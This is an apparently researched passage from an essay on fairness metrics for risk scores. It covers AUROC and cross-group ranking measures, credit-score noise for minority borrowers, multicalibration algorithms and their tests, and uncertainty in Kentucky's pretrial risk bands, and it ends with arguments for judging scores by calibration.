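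In the worked example, the AUROC is 0.71 in A and 0.68 in B, each with a margin of error of about 0.03. The margin on the difference is about 0.04, so the gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. If B had 100 people instead of 1,000, its margin would be about 0.10, and the auditor could learn very little.

The auditor should also include people whom earlier decisions excluded, if their outcomes can be estimated. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that gaps in AUROC between groups tended to be smaller among approved mortgage applicants than among all applicants. A lender that tested its score only on existing customers would probably underestimate these gaps.

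If nobody knows which groups to compare, Neher and Wolfson's tree method can search for groups with unusual true positive rates as well as miscalibrated ones.

Even an AUROC gap too large to be chance doesn't prove that the score is worse for one group. If a score gives everyone's exact risk, its AUROC depends only on how those risks are distributed. Suppose a group has the same 40% base rate as A, but half of its members have a risk of 0.3 and half a risk of 0.5. Exact scores would give an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 in A, because the members' risks are more alike. The gap between A and B in the worked example also comes entirely from the mix of people in each group, since a score of 0.6 corresponds to the same risk in both.

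A group's AUROC can be low because of how the group was defined. If a model relies heavily on age, its AUROC will probably be lower among people aged 70 to 75 than in the whole population, because their ages are too similar to help rank them. The depression model used only demographic information, and Petersen and colleagues defined their groups by characteristics such as income, so this may explain some of the low figures.

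AUROC has other limits:

- **It ignores calibration.** Halving every score in a group leaves its AUROC unchanged.
- **It covers every possible threshold.** A hospital that treats only the top few percent of patients should care mostly about ranking near the top, which a *partial* AUROC measures.
- **It can flatter a score when the outcome is rare.** Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have a disease, and a test flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. The AUROC is 0.85, but only 80 of the 1,070 people flagged have the disease.

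When one outcome is much rarer than the other, Petersen and colleagues switch to precision-recall-gain curves, which use the positive predictive value and adjust for different base rates. They don't prescribe a measure for everyone, because the best choice depends on the application.

### Ranking people from different groups against each other

When people compete for a fixed number of places, their rank against members of other groups also matters. xAUC is the chance that a random person with the outcome in one group scores above a random person without it in another. In the worked example, xAUC is 0.80 for people in A with the outcome against people in B without it, but only 0.58 for people in B with the outcome against people in A without it. The AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.68 do not reflect this large difference.

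The scores are perfectly calibrated, so this gap is not a flaw in them. Like separation, xAUC compares people according to their actual outcomes, so it conflicts with calibration in the same way when base rates differ. Giving everyone in B a score of 0.3 would narrow the gap to 0.75 against 0.67, but the scores would no longer distinguish between people in B. An auditor who looked only at xAUC might count that as an improvement.

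Many medical scores predict how soon an event will happen, but researchers lose track of some patients before it does. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adapts xAUC to this situation. Its measure, xCI, is the share of pairs of people in which the one who had the event first also had the higher predicted risk. A pair counts only if the researchers saw the earlier event while the other person was still in the study.

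Early events are easier to observe than late ones, so pairs like this are not a random sample. The researchers correct for this by giving each pair a weight of 1 / (Ka × Kb), where Ka and Kb are the shares of each group still under observation when the earlier event happens. For example, if those shares are 80% and 50%, the pair counts 2.5 times.

The ordinary measure for such data, the concordance index, is a weighted average of xCI over all combinations of groups. If members of one group rarely have the event first, those pairs get little weight, and a model can rank them badly without lowering its overall figure much. Wang and colleagues found large differences beneath the usual figures:

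| | Ranking within each group | Ranking across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year stroke risk, standard Cox model | Black people 0.718, white people 0.754 | 0.835 when the black person had the stroke first, 0.622 when the white person did |
| Cardiovascular disease, PREVENT equations | Men 0.745, women 0.825 | 0.815 when the man had the event first, 0.755 when the woman did |

Wang and colleagues tested PREVENT, the American Heart Association's risk calculator, on the records of about 20,000 patients. It ranked women against each other more accurately than it ranked men against each other, but it was more likely to wrongly rank a woman below a man than a man below a woman. Wang and colleagues conclude that women could lose out if a health system used PREVENT to decide who gets preventive care first.

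But the worked example shows that an accurate model can produce the same pattern if men are at higher risk on average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. In their mathematical model, raising one group's predicted risk doesn't change the ranking within either group, but it improves the ranking between groups when that group's members have the event first and worsens it when they don't.

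They also predicted deaths among 7,874 people aged 50 and over in Minnesota. With sex as an input, the model ranked pairs of one man and one woman correctly 80% of the time when the man died first and 43% of the time when the woman did. Without that input, the figures were 64% and 63%. The second model's figures are more equal, but whether it is better depends partly on whether it is still calibrated for both women and men.

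The measure is most useful for waiting lists and referral queues, where moving one person up moves another down. If a clinic can treat everyone who is eligible, their order matters less.

### Credit scores tell lenders less about minority borrowers

Blattner and Nelson studied how mortgage lending in the United States is affected when credit scores rank people better in some groups than in others. They linked credit records for 50 million people to data on income, property and lenders, and tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. To estimate the risk of rejected mortgage applicants, they checked whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years.

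| Mortgage applicants | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Minority | 0.805 |
| Non-minority | 0.863 |
| Lowest quarter by income | 0.787 |
| Everyone else | 0.868 |

Blattner and Nelson then built a model of how lenders use this information. A lender who knows that a score is noisy should give it less weight and rely more on the average for similar applicants. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others.

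Suppose a lender gives equal weight to a non-minority applicant's score and the average for that group. If the noise in minority applicants' scores is 2.2 times as high and nothing else changes, the score's weight drops from 50% to 17%. When a minority applicant looks much safer than the group's average, the lender would then count only about a sixth of the difference, instead of half. Good borrowers in that group can therefore miss the cutoff even if the lender applies the same standard to everyone.

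Lenders seem to apply a similar standard to minority and other applicants. Blattner and Nelson looked at the extra loans banks made just before regulators examined their lending to poorer communities. These loans show how risky applicants are when they barely qualify. The default rate on them was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others.

In their simulation, making the score as precise for minority applicants as for others raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of this gain came from approving people whom lenders had wrongly rejected. The same change for low-income applicants raised their approval rate by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also identified bad risks whom lenders had been approving.

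Unlike the AUROC gaps, these results depend on the model's assumptions, including that lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is and that risk and noise follow normal distributions. The low-income estimate is less certain because the regulators' examinations had a less clear effect on lending to that group.

### Find the cause before trying to close the gap

A score may rank people in one group inaccurately because the formula doesn't suit that group, because the inputs contain too little information about its members, or because their outcomes are harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson tested each explanation.

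To test whether a different formula would narrow the gap, the researchers trained new models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 items from their credit reports. They fitted a separate model for each group, then tried giving both groups equal weight in training. Neither approach narrowed the gap much, which suggests that letting lenders use race in the formula wouldn't help much either.

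Credit reports that contain little information predict poorly. The AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Such differences in credit files accounted for roughly half of the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted, and adding records of payday loans didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes their first default harder to predict. They couldn't rule out that other data, such as bank transactions, would help.

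Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better formulas. They trained a machine learning model on credit reports from a panel of one million households and compared it with a widely used credit score. Their model raised the average AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.91, with the largest gains for young, low-income and minority borrowers. It put less weight on the length of credit history and on recent credit applications, which count against people just starting to borrow.

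The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Blattner and Nelson's models performed about as well as the commercial score, so their experiments show that fitting groups separately doesn't help a model of that quality. Albanesi and Vamossy show that a much better model can extract more information from thin files. Their data included zip codes but not race, so their results for minority borrowers are probably less direct. Neither study shows that a better formula could eliminate the gap.

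Petersen and colleagues also think that more and better data will often help more than changes to the algorithm. Adding examples helps when the training data include too few members of a group, but if the developers have recorded the wrong information about those people, they need new inputs instead. In lending, a shortage of data can sustain itself, because people who are refused credit can't build the record that would make their scores more accurate.

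If a group's outcomes are harder to predict, no score can close the gap without making predictions worse for everyone else. Decision-makers can still use other information alongside the score. When Blattner and Nelson simulated lenders who used credit scores alone, without information such as an applicant's debts relative to income, the gap between groups in wrongful refusals grew.

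## Look for differences in risk among people with the same score

A score can be calibrated in every group and still be the same for people with very different risks. For example, half of the 500 people in group A who score 0.6 might have a risk of 0.9 and the other half a risk of 0.3.

| People in A who score 0.6 | Number | With the outcome | Without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0.9 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
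| Risk of 0.3 | 250 | 75 | 175 |
| Together | 500 | 300 | 200 |

The bottom row matches the original example, so the base rate, error rates and predictive value in A stay the same. But a rule meant to flag people with a risk of at least 0.5 now flags 250 people whose risk is only 0.3, and 175 of the 200 false positives in A are among them.

*Within-score heterogeneity* means differences in actual risk among people with the same score. A calibration check misses these differences because it compares each score with the average outcome at that score. Comparing AUROC between groups may not help either. A score that distinguished the two halves would raise the AUROC in A from 0.71 to 0.79, but an auditor who doesn't know this will see only that 0.71 is already higher than the 0.68 in B. If everyone in B who scores 0.6 has a risk of 0.6, then only A contains people the rule flags even though their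 risk is below the threshold.

What an auditor can do about this depends on whether anything in the records tells the two halves apart.

### When the records tell them apart

Suppose the 250 low-risk people all have steady jobs and the 250 high-risk people don't. Suppose also that the court's files record employment but the formula ignores it. An auditor who plots calibration separately for people with jobs will find that 30% of those who score 0.6 have the outcome. The developers can then add employment to the formula.

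The problem is harder to find when it takes a combination of features to separate people. Suppose the 500 people consist of four sets of 125, with these risks:

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Women | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Men have an average risk of 0.6, and so do women, people under 30 and people over 30. The score therefore passes checks by sex and by age, though it is wrong by 30 points for everyone. The tree method of Neher and Wolfson would probably miss this error too. It chooses each split by testing one characteristic at a time, so it would find no gap by sex or age and never split.

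Checking every combination of features by hand soon becomes impractical. With 20 yes/no features, there are 77,520 subgroups defined by four of them. An auditor who tested each one at the usual 5% significance level would get almost 3,900 false alarms even if the score were perfect.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a standard for this situation and an algorithm that meets it. The standard, *multicalibration*, requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every subgroup in a large collection, and the subgroups may overlap. For a tolerance α, the people in a subgroup who get score s must have an average risk within α of s, after leaving out at most a share α of the subgroup.

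The collection can't include every possible set of people, because one such set is everyone who turned out to have the outcome, and only a perfect score would be calibrated for them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to subgroups that a simple rule can pick out from the recorded data, such as a combination of four features or a small decision tree. They also exclude very small subgroups. A richer collection gives more protection. The subgroups don't have to be defined by race or sex, but if they are, correcting the scores means using race or sex to calculate them, which raises the same legal difficulty as it does for PATTERN.

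Multicalibration would also expose the lender who gives everyone in group B a score of 0.3, as long as the applicants' files still contain the information that separates good borrowers from bad ones.

### How the algorithm corrects a score

The algorithm looks for a subgroup whose scores are wrong, fixes them, and looks again:

1. Start by giving everyone a score of 0.5. (A variant starts from an existing model's scores.)
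2. Divide the range of scores into narrow bands. Within each subgroup, take the people whose scores fall in the same band, and skip any set that is too small.
3. Compare the set's average score with the share of its members who have the outcome. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, add it to the score of everyone in the set, without letting any score go below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until every set passes, then give everyone in a band that band's average score.

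In the example, the algorithm would start with a score of 0.6 for all 500 people. Because 90% of the men under 30 have the outcome, it would add 0.3 to their scores. It would then subtract 0.3 from the scores of the women under 30 and finish after two more corrections.

This is harder when subgroups overlap. Some people with a past arrest are young men, so raising young men's scores may leave the scores of people with a past arrest miscalibrated. If that happens, the algorithm has to return to a subgroup it has already corrected, and it isn't obvious that it will ever finish.

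The proof that the corrections eventually end uses the sum, over everyone, of the squared distance between a person's score and their true risk. If the scores of n people are too high or too low by d on average, shifting each score by d to correct this reduces the sum by n × d². In the example, the sum starts at 500 × 0.3² = 45, and each of the four corrections removes 125 × 0.3² = 11.25, which brings it to zero. A correction may worsen another subgroup's calibration, but it always reduces the sum.

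In a population of N people, the total squared error can't exceed N, because no score can be wrong by more than 1. If the bands have width λ and every subgroup contains at least a share γ of the population, the algorithm corrects only sets of at least αλγN people whose scores are wrong by at least α. With exact outcome rates, each correction therefore reduces the total by at least α³λγN, so there can be at most 1 / (α³λγ) corrections.

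That limit is 1.6 million for a tolerance of 5 points, bands 10 points wide and subgroups of at least 5% of the population. A typical run should need far fewer than this worst case. The limit doesn't depend on the number of subgroups, although a longer list takes longer to search.

The same argument shows that multicalibration doesn't have to make predictions less accurate. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the corrections can only reduce squared error, though they make the model more complicated. The method of Pleiss and colleagues, by contrast, equalises one kind of error by making some people's scores less accurate.

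The algorithm has to estimate outcome rates from a sample. It uses the same sample many times, and each correction affects which sets it checks next, so it can fit the scores to chance patterns in the sample. To limit this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a technique from data privacy in which the algorithm submits its current average score for a set and receives the estimated outcome rate only if that score is clearly wrong.

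The data this method needs grows slowly with the number of subgroups but quickly with the precision required. Under its guarantee, halving the tolerance takes about 45 times as much data.

A hospital or court also has to score people who weren't in the sample. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the original description of the algorithm leaves this step out. The solution is to save the corrections and apply them all, in the order they were made, to each new person's score.

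### Ordinary training is often good enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether these corrections help in practice. They used five datasets of ordinary records (such as incomes, loans and medical visits), two of text and two of images. For each dataset, they chose 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups, such as black women or married people over 60, and measured the calibration error in the worst subgroup. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, using the original and a newer family of methods.

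They also tried *isotonic regression*, an ordinary calibration method that replaces each score with a fitted outcome rate that never falls as the score rises. Like Platt scaling, it applies the same correction to everyone, regardless of subgroup.

The table gives their results for two kinds of model on the medical data. Naive Bayes is a simple method known for producing badly calibrated scores.

| | Neural network: worst subgroup error | Neural network: accuracy | Naive Bayes: worst subgroup error | Naive Bayes: accuracy |
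|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.6 points | 86.4% | 28.7 points | 71.4% |
| With isotonic regression | 8.9 points | 86.4% | 12.2 points | 83.1% |
| With the original multicalibration algorithm | 10.4 points | 83.5% | 10.4 points | 83.5% |
| With the newer algorithms | 7.6 points | 86.4% | 15.5 points | 82.8% |

No method improved the neural network by a statistically significant amount. This fits the work of Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, who showed that a model with low excess error must be roughly calibrated within groups. Naive Bayes improved greatly, but most of the gain came from isotonic regression.

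The original algorithm's results are the same for both models and for the four other kinds of model the researchers tried. They chose the best version of each method from many settings, some of which reserved all the training data for the corrections. Presumably they chose one of those settings here. If so, the algorithm built a score from scratch, with no contribution from the underlying model.

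Reserving data for corrections leaves less for training the model, which can make it less accurate. On a set of mortgage applications, the neural network's worst subgroup error was lowest when the researchers set aside 40% of the training data, but its accuracy was highest when they set aside 10%. Choosing the better calibration lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Using the same data for both training and corrections usually brought no benefit, and on some datasets it made the worst subgroup error much larger.

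The original algorithm did better on text and images, where the researchers had more data and larger models. It reduced the worst subgroup error in five of six experiments. For a model that looks for cancer in images of lymph nodes, the error fell from 7 points to 2. For a model that detects abusive online comments, it fell from 6 points to 4.3, but isotonic regression did better, reducing it to 3.2.

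Hansen and colleagues recommend trying an ordinary calibration method first and then checking the worst subgroup. Isotonic regression is fast and has no settings to tune, whereas the multicalibration algorithms were so sensitive to their settings that many versions did no better than ordinary training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites the same result, that ordinary calibration sometimes gives better multicalibration than a method designed for it. It attributes part of the difficulty to multicalibration algorithms rounding scores into bands at every step.

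These findings apply only to the subgroups the researchers chose, each of which made up at least 0.5% of the data. A model could pass the test for all of them and still be badly wrong for people with a combination of features that the researchers didn't test.

### A version that finds the subgroups itself

Meta has since used multicalibration on a large scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for which developers need to list only features, such as age and country, instead of subgroups. The method trains a set of small decision trees to predict the outcome from those features and the model's current score. If the scores are too high for young people in one country, for example, the trees can lower them. The method repeats the training with the corrected scores until predictions on separate test data stop improving. If the first round doesn't improve them,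 the method keeps the original scores.

The researchers tried this method on 11 public datasets, starting from a simple logistic regression. Across a very large collection of subgroups, the method reduced their measure of multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. On only the short lists of subgroups that Hansen and colleagues had used, the reductions were 54% for the method, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the original algorithm.

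These gains look much larger than the ones Hansen and colleagues found, partly because the two teams measured error differently. Tax and colleagues count how many standard errors the worst subgroup is from perfect calibration, so the same gap counts as a larger error in a larger dataset. Their average before any correction was 29 standard errors, which is a gap of 4.5 percentage points for a subgroup of 100,000 people with scores near 0.4, but only 1.4 points for a subgroup of a million. Some of the improvement probably also comes from adding flexible trees to a very simple model.

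The second explanation doesn't apply to Meta's own tests, since the models there already used decision trees. In live trials, the new method beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models, and Meta adopted it for those 24. On another Meta platform, it reduced overall calibration error for 86% of 120 models. For the worst tenth of models, that error rose by about 8% or more. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training a model on one population and testing it on another.

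Hundreds of Meta's models now use the method, which makes more than a million predictions per second. This answers the complaint that multicalibration is too slow and fragile for real systems. But the live trials measured predictions for all users together, so they don't show how much fairer the scores became for any subgroup.

### When nothing in the records tells them apart

Now suppose the two halves of the 500 people look identical in the files. Neither a subgroup check nor a better formula can separate them. If the court releases each person once, about 300 will have the outcome, whether everyone has a risk of 0.6 or half have 0.9 and half 0.3. The court could tell these situations apart by releasing everyone twice.

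| Outcomes in two releases | If everyone has a risk of 0.6 | If half have 0.9 and half have 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both times | 180 people | 225 people |
| Once | 240 people | 150 people |
| Neither time | 80 people | 125 people |

When people with the same score differ in risk, their individual results repeat more often than chance would predict. The amount of repetition shows how much their risks differ, but it takes many more observations to identify who has the higher risk. Someone who had the outcome both times has a 90% chance of belonging to the high-risk half, while someone who had it once could easily belong to either half.

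### Risk bands in Kentucky

Lum, Dunson and Johndrow (2021), in *Closer than they appear*, used this idea to measure differences in risk among people with the same score on a real risk assessment. Their data covered roughly 463,000 arrests in Kentucky, from July 2014 to the end of 2018, after which the person was released before trial. The outcome was whether the person missed at least one court date before the case ended, which happened after 20.7% of these arrests. Many people appeared in the data more than once, but about 142,000 had only one release in the training data.

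Kentucky uses a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, which put defendants into six bands according to their risk of missing court. Lum and colleagues built a model with the tool's inputs and a few others, including age, current charge, criminal record and past missed court dates. They then added a personal effect for each defendant, a number that raises or lowers that person's risk in every case:

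risk = Φ(effect of the recorded features + personal effect)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The personal effects follow a bell curve around a common average, and the model estimates the curve's width from people with repeated arrests. The width would be close to zero if people with the same features behaved alike, but the estimate was about 0.45.

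A width of 0.45 means that personal risk varies widely among people with the same recorded features. For example, among people whose recorded features give them a 20% risk if their personal effect is average, about two-thirds have a personal risk between 10% and 35%, and 95% have one between 4% and 52%.

The model passed an ordinary calibration check on arrests from 2018, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. The table shows the results for the state's bands and for bands of the same size based on the new model's predictions.

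| Band | State's bands: predicted | State's bands: missed court | New bands: predicted | New bands: missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| 2 | 13% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 18% | 18% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 26% | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| 5 | 36% | 36% | 37% | 35% |
| 6 | 41% | 36% | 54% | 50% |

The predictions were close to the observed rates in every band except the top one, and the margins of error were small, about one point for most bands. But those margins apply only to the average of each band. They shrink as the sample grows, however much the people in the band differ from each other.

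Lum and colleagues next estimated the probability that a person's own risk fell within the range of their assigned band. It was only 0.25 for the state's bands, 0.32 for the new bands in the table, and 0.39 when an algorithm chose the boundaries by grouping similar predictions.

The assignments were most reliable in the lowest and highest bands. People in the state's lowest band had a 61% chance of belonging there and a 9% chance of having a risk in the range of the top three bands. People in the highest band had a 56% chance of belonging there and a 17% chance of having a risk in the range of the bottom three. Most arrests fell in the middle bands, where the chance of a correct assignment was low.

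These figures make the tool look somewhat worse than it is, because some of the bands are very narrow. The second band covers risks from about 11% to 15%, so a person in that band with a risk of 16% counts as misplaced, even though a difference of one percentage point wouldn't matter to a judge.

Another of their tests avoids this problem by using a single cutoff. For each arrest, the researchers calculated a range that had a 95% chance of containing the person's risk, and checked whether the whole range was above or below 25%. The whole range was on one side of 25% for only 7% of arrests. For the rest, the researchers couldn't be that confident whether the person's risk was above or below 25%. They could never be 99% sure that someone was more likely than not to miss court.

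Observing each person more times reduces uncertainty about their risk only slowly. Lum and colleagues conclude that even 50 arrests and releases per person would leave substantial uncertainty. Someone with a 20% risk would miss court after about 10 of those releases, and that record alone would be consistent with any risk from about 9% to 31%. Courts will never have that much evidence about most of the people they judge.

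### What the Kentucky result depends on

The model's main assumption is that a person's hidden tendency to miss court never changes. Their risk can change from one arrest to the next only through recorded features, such as age or past convictions. But someone may lose their home, miss several court dates, and become reliable again after finding somewhere to live. Lum and colleagues argue that allowing for such changes would only make their estimates for each person less certain, because they have so few observations of anyone.

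When they replaced the bell curve with a mixture of up to 30 separate types of people, their conclusions hardly changed. They assumed that the recorded features combine in a simple way, as they do in most risk tools, and pointed out that more complex models predict about as well in criminal justice.

Their interpretation of the personal effect is more open to question. That effect absorbs everything that stays the same between a person's arrests and isn't among the inputs. This could include how far they live from the courthouse, or whether their county sends reminders of court dates, since the inputs contained nothing about where people lived. If courts recorded more information, subgroup checks might therefore find some of the hidden differences.

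The study didn't compare racial groups either. It shows that people in the same band can differ greatly in risk, but not whether these differences are larger for black or white defendants, or whether the tool places more low-risk people of one race in high bands.

### Whether a person has one true risk

All of this assumes that each person has a risk of their own, separate from the average of people like them. Hart and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2007, when they argued that risk tools' estimates for individuals are too uncertain to guide decisions about them. Lum and colleagues accept that the statistics behind that argument were faulty, but still consider the question it raised important.

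In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) doubts that the question has a clear answer. Everyone belongs to many groups with different outcome rates, and the data don't determine which rate is the person's own. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In one study he cites, 52% of released offenders with low activity in a certain part of the brain were rearrested within four years, compared with 31% of those with high activity. But a newly released man with low activity also has an age, a criminal record and a home address, and each combination of these facts may give a different rate. The philosopher Lily Hu uses the same problem to question whether a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone.

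Dawid also tries starting from individual risks and asking which values would match the frequencies people later observe. These values are essentially unique, but only relative to a given body of information, and they are usually impossible to compute. He concludes that the concept of individual risk remains deeply problematic but can still be useful in practice.

In the worked example, a low-risk person in A has a risk of 0.6 given the score alone, 0.3 given a file that includes their job, and 0 or 1 with hindsight. If Dawid is right, none of these is the person's one true risk, and the court hasn't misclassified anyone merely because different information would give a different number.

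The criticism of the score still holds when the information the score leaves out is in the files. The auditor can say that 30% of the people with jobs who scored 0.6 had the outcome. This is a statement about a group, so it requires no theory of individual risk. Multicalibration doesn't require one either, because it also compares scores with outcomes in groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define a person's true risk as the probability of the outcome given all the information available to the algorithm.

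The Kentucky finding holds in a weaker form. Lum and colleagues cite Dawid and treat individual probabilities as statements about what someone can reasonably believe given the evidence. On that reading, the 0.25 means that if the court could observe each person through many more releases, most of their estimated risks would move out of the band. This is a prediction about future records, which more data could prove wrong. It doesn't mean that the state put three-quarters of people in the wrong band.

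It is less clear whether this should change a judge's decision. Lum and colleagues imagine a band in which 35% of people miss court. A judge might detain all of them if each had a risk of about 35%, but hesitate on learning that a quarter have a risk below 20% and another quarter have a risk above 50%. If the judge cares only about the total numbers of missed court dates and people in jail, this information makes no difference, because the judge can't tell who the safer people are and detaining the whole band has the same result either way. It matters to a judge who thinks that jailing a low-risk person is a special wrong, even when nobody can tell who that person is. But if individual risk exists only relative to information, and the court has used everything it knows, it is unclear who has suffered that wrong.

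Either way, the finding gives courts a reason to look for better information before detaining people in the middle bands. Lum and colleagues recommend telling officials how uncertain these assignments are, both when a jurisdiction decides whether to adopt a tool and when a judge uses one.

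## The case for judging by calibration

When base rates differ, no imperfect score can satisfy both sufficiency and separation, so anyone judging a system has to decide which criterion matters more. People who favour calibration base their case partly on how decision-makers use scores and partly on the limits of what can be inferred from unequal error rates.

### Users should be able to take a score at face value

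A judge who reads that a defendant has a 60% risk of reoffending should not need to know the defendant's race to interpret the number. If defendants given a 60% risk actually reoffended 70% of the time in one group and 50% in the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the groups differently. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) calls this an incentive for statistical discrimination, which means using group membership because it helps to predict the outcome. A judge who didn't know about the difference would make decisions that were less justified for one group than for the other.

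COMPAS creates this problem for women, whose risk it overestimates. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, anecdotal evidence suggests that some judges discount women's scores in their heads. Others presumably don't, so a woman's chance of release may depend on which judge she gets. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men instead, and its Supreme Court approved this in 2016 because it makes the estimates more accurate.

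Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, thinks this argument promises too much, because a score can be calibrated for some of the groups a person belongs to and not for others. In her example, eight equally large sets of people all have a score of 8, which is supposed to mean a risk of 80%. Their actual outcome rates are:

| | Men aged 35 | Women aged 35 | Men aged 20 | Women aged 20 |
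|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% for black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, female and 20. Her score of 8 means 80% if the judge considers only that she is white, 67.5% if the judge considers only that she is a woman, and 70% if the judge considers all three facts.

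This is the reference class problem again. The judge must assume that race is the right class for both Emily and a black man, and that nothing else about them matters, to conclude from calibration by race that their 8s mean the same thing. Calibrating the score for more groups helps but can't solve the problem, because only a perfect score is calibrated for every group. Hu adds that a judge who had a method for finding each person's correct class could look up the probability directly and wouldn't need calibration.

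A defender of calibration could fall back on the weaker claim that scores mean the same thing on average for each group. Hu considers this little consolation to someone whose own score is misleading.

Hu is right that a calibration check by race doesn't establish what one person's score means, but the practical argument doesn't need it to. If the score passes that check, a judge who knows only Emily's score and race has no reason to adjust the score for her race, though a judge who can also see that she is a woman does have a reason to adjust it. The argument therefore supports checking calibration for every characteristic that users can see, which is a stricter standard than the usual check by race. Hu would answer that a judge with little information has to settle for some reference class, but that this doesn't make it a good one. That is true, but as she says, it applies to every group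 statistic, so it gives no reason to prefer equalized odds.

### Fixed costs of error lead to a single threshold

The next argument starts from the consequences of a decision. Suppose that flagging a person who would have the outcome does an amount of good b, compared with not flagging them, and that flagging a person who wouldn't have it does an amount of harm c. For someone with a risk of r, the expected gain from a flag is:

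r × b − (1 − r) × c

This is zero or more when:

r ≥ c / (b + c)

If b and c are equal, the threshold is 50%, which gives the rule in the worked example. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reaches the same result by assigning separate values to true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

In pretrial cases, detention does the same harm, d, whether or not the person would have offended. If preventing a crime is worth v, then c = d and b = v − d, so the threshold is d / v. A society that would detain four people to prevent one violent crime should use a threshold of 25%.

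The formula doesn't include group membership. If b and c are the same for everyone, the best rule applies one threshold to everyone, and any departure from it gives worse results on average. Suppose a court passes over someone with a risk of 0.6 and flags someone with a risk of 0.2 instead. On average, that swap produces 0.4 fewer true positives and 0.4 more false positives, whatever groups the two people belong to.

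*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calculates what equal false positive rates would require in Broward County, where the outcome was arrest for a violent crime. If 25% is the best threshold for everyone, the best way to equalise the rates is a threshold of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but its discussion treats the white threshold as the stricter one, and only a higher threshold could lower the rate for black defendants.) Both groups could end up worse off. White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% would go to jail although the benefit doesn't justify it. Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31% would go free, and many of their victims would probably be black.

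The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* makes the broader claim that the popular mathematical definitions of fairness typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that another available policy would do better on every goal at stake.

Calibration matters because the formula applies to a person's risk, but a court sees only a score. If women's scores are 10 points too high, a single threshold on scores holds women to a stricter standard than men. A court with one fixed threshold doesn't need full calibration, because it only needs to know whether each person's risk is above or below that threshold. But different users weigh the possible harms differently, and a calibrated score lets each apply their own threshold.

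One objection is that wrongly jailing some people does more harm than wrongly jailing others. Jailing a single parent, for example, also harms the children. If wrongly jailing a single parent does twice as much harm as wrongly jailing someone else, the threshold for single parents rises from 50% to 2 / (1 + 2) = 67%, and those with a risk of 60% should go free.

There is also no neutral way to set these values. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) argue that any choice of how to value outcomes is contested and political. They also note that adding up everyone's well-being treats two outcomes with the same total as equally good, even if one is far more unequal. A threshold that maximises such a total is best only if one accepts that way of counting.

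Sometimes the formula doesn't apply, because the value of selecting one person depends on who else is selected. A university that wants a diverse class may value an applicant differently depending on which other students it admits. A lender may not have enough money to lend to every qualified applicant. Decisions can also change how people behave later. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites a theoretical model of hiring in which separate thresholds encourage an under-represented group to invest in training, until employers no longer need separate thresholds.

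These objections weaken the case for a single threshold more than the case for calibration. A court that sets the threshold at 67% for parents still has to know which parents have a risk above 67%. But *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes calibration as largely incidental to the appeal of threshold rules. A threshold rule requires the best available estimate of each person's risk, and such estimates are typically calibrated. A single threshold can be discriminatory when it is applied to a calibrated score that ignores useful information, like the redlining bank's.

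### Error rates depend on who else is in the group

A group's false positive rate is an average over everyone in the group who doesn't have the outcome, including people whose risk is far from the threshold. The rate can therefore change a lot without the system treating anyone differently.

Suppose 1,000 more people join group A in the worked example, all with a score of 0.2. As before, 20% of the people with that score have the outcome.

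| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6 (flagged) | 500 people, 300 with the outcome | 500 people, 300 with the outcome | 250 people, 150 with the outcome |
| Score 0.2 (not flagged) | 500 people, 100 with the outcome | 1,500 people, 300 with the outcome | 750 people, 150 with the outcome |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 = 33.3% | 200 of 1,400 = 14.3% | 100 of 700 = 14.3% |
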